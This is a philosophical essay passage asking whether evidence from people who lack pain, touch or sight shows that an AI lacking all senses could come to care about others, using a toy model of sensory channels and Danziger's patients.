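Even if people who lack only one of pain, touch, sight, hearing or facial movement can learn to care about others, that doesn't show that an AI lacking all five can, because the remaining four may compensate for the missing one.

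A toy model shows how much the human cases leave open. Suppose that concern for others develops in anyone who has at least k of eight channels: sight, hearing, smell, taste, touch, temperature, pain and the sense of the body's internal state. If someone who lacks one channel still develops concern, k is at most seven. Kim has no touch, temperature or pain and almost no taste, so if we accept her lasting friendships as evidence of concern, k is at most four. An AI with none of the eight would develop concern only if k were zero, and no known person has close to zero channels. Real channels are also unequal, so Kim's development with sight and hearing does not show that someone could develop concern with smell and taste.

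Counting channels such as touch and sight also leaves out the caregivers and evolved drives that everyone in these studies had. An AI has no such drives unless its design or training gives it something like them.

We also cannot conclude that an AI is unable to care just because it lacks every channel that people use. Danziger's patients learned to judge pain without the experience that most people rely on, and an AI might come to care about people in a way that no human does. A language model has text to learn from and its developers' feedback as a kind of reward. We cannot learn from the human cases whether these could replace a parent's voice and a full stomach, because nobody has grown up with only text and feedback.

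The human cases do support a weaker conclusion. People can form attachments without touch or without sight, and can have ordinary empathy scores without ever having felt pain, so the lack of any one of these is a poor reason to think that an AI could not care about anybody. The objection that an AI has never been in pain would apply equally to Danziger's patients. A much better objection is that nothing in the AI makes other people's welfare matter to it, because none of the people in these cases is known to lack whatever makes others' welfare matter to them. To answer this objection, developers would need to identify what in the AI's design or training makes people's welfare matter to it, and show that this still affects what the AI does when somebody's welfare conflicts with finishing a task.
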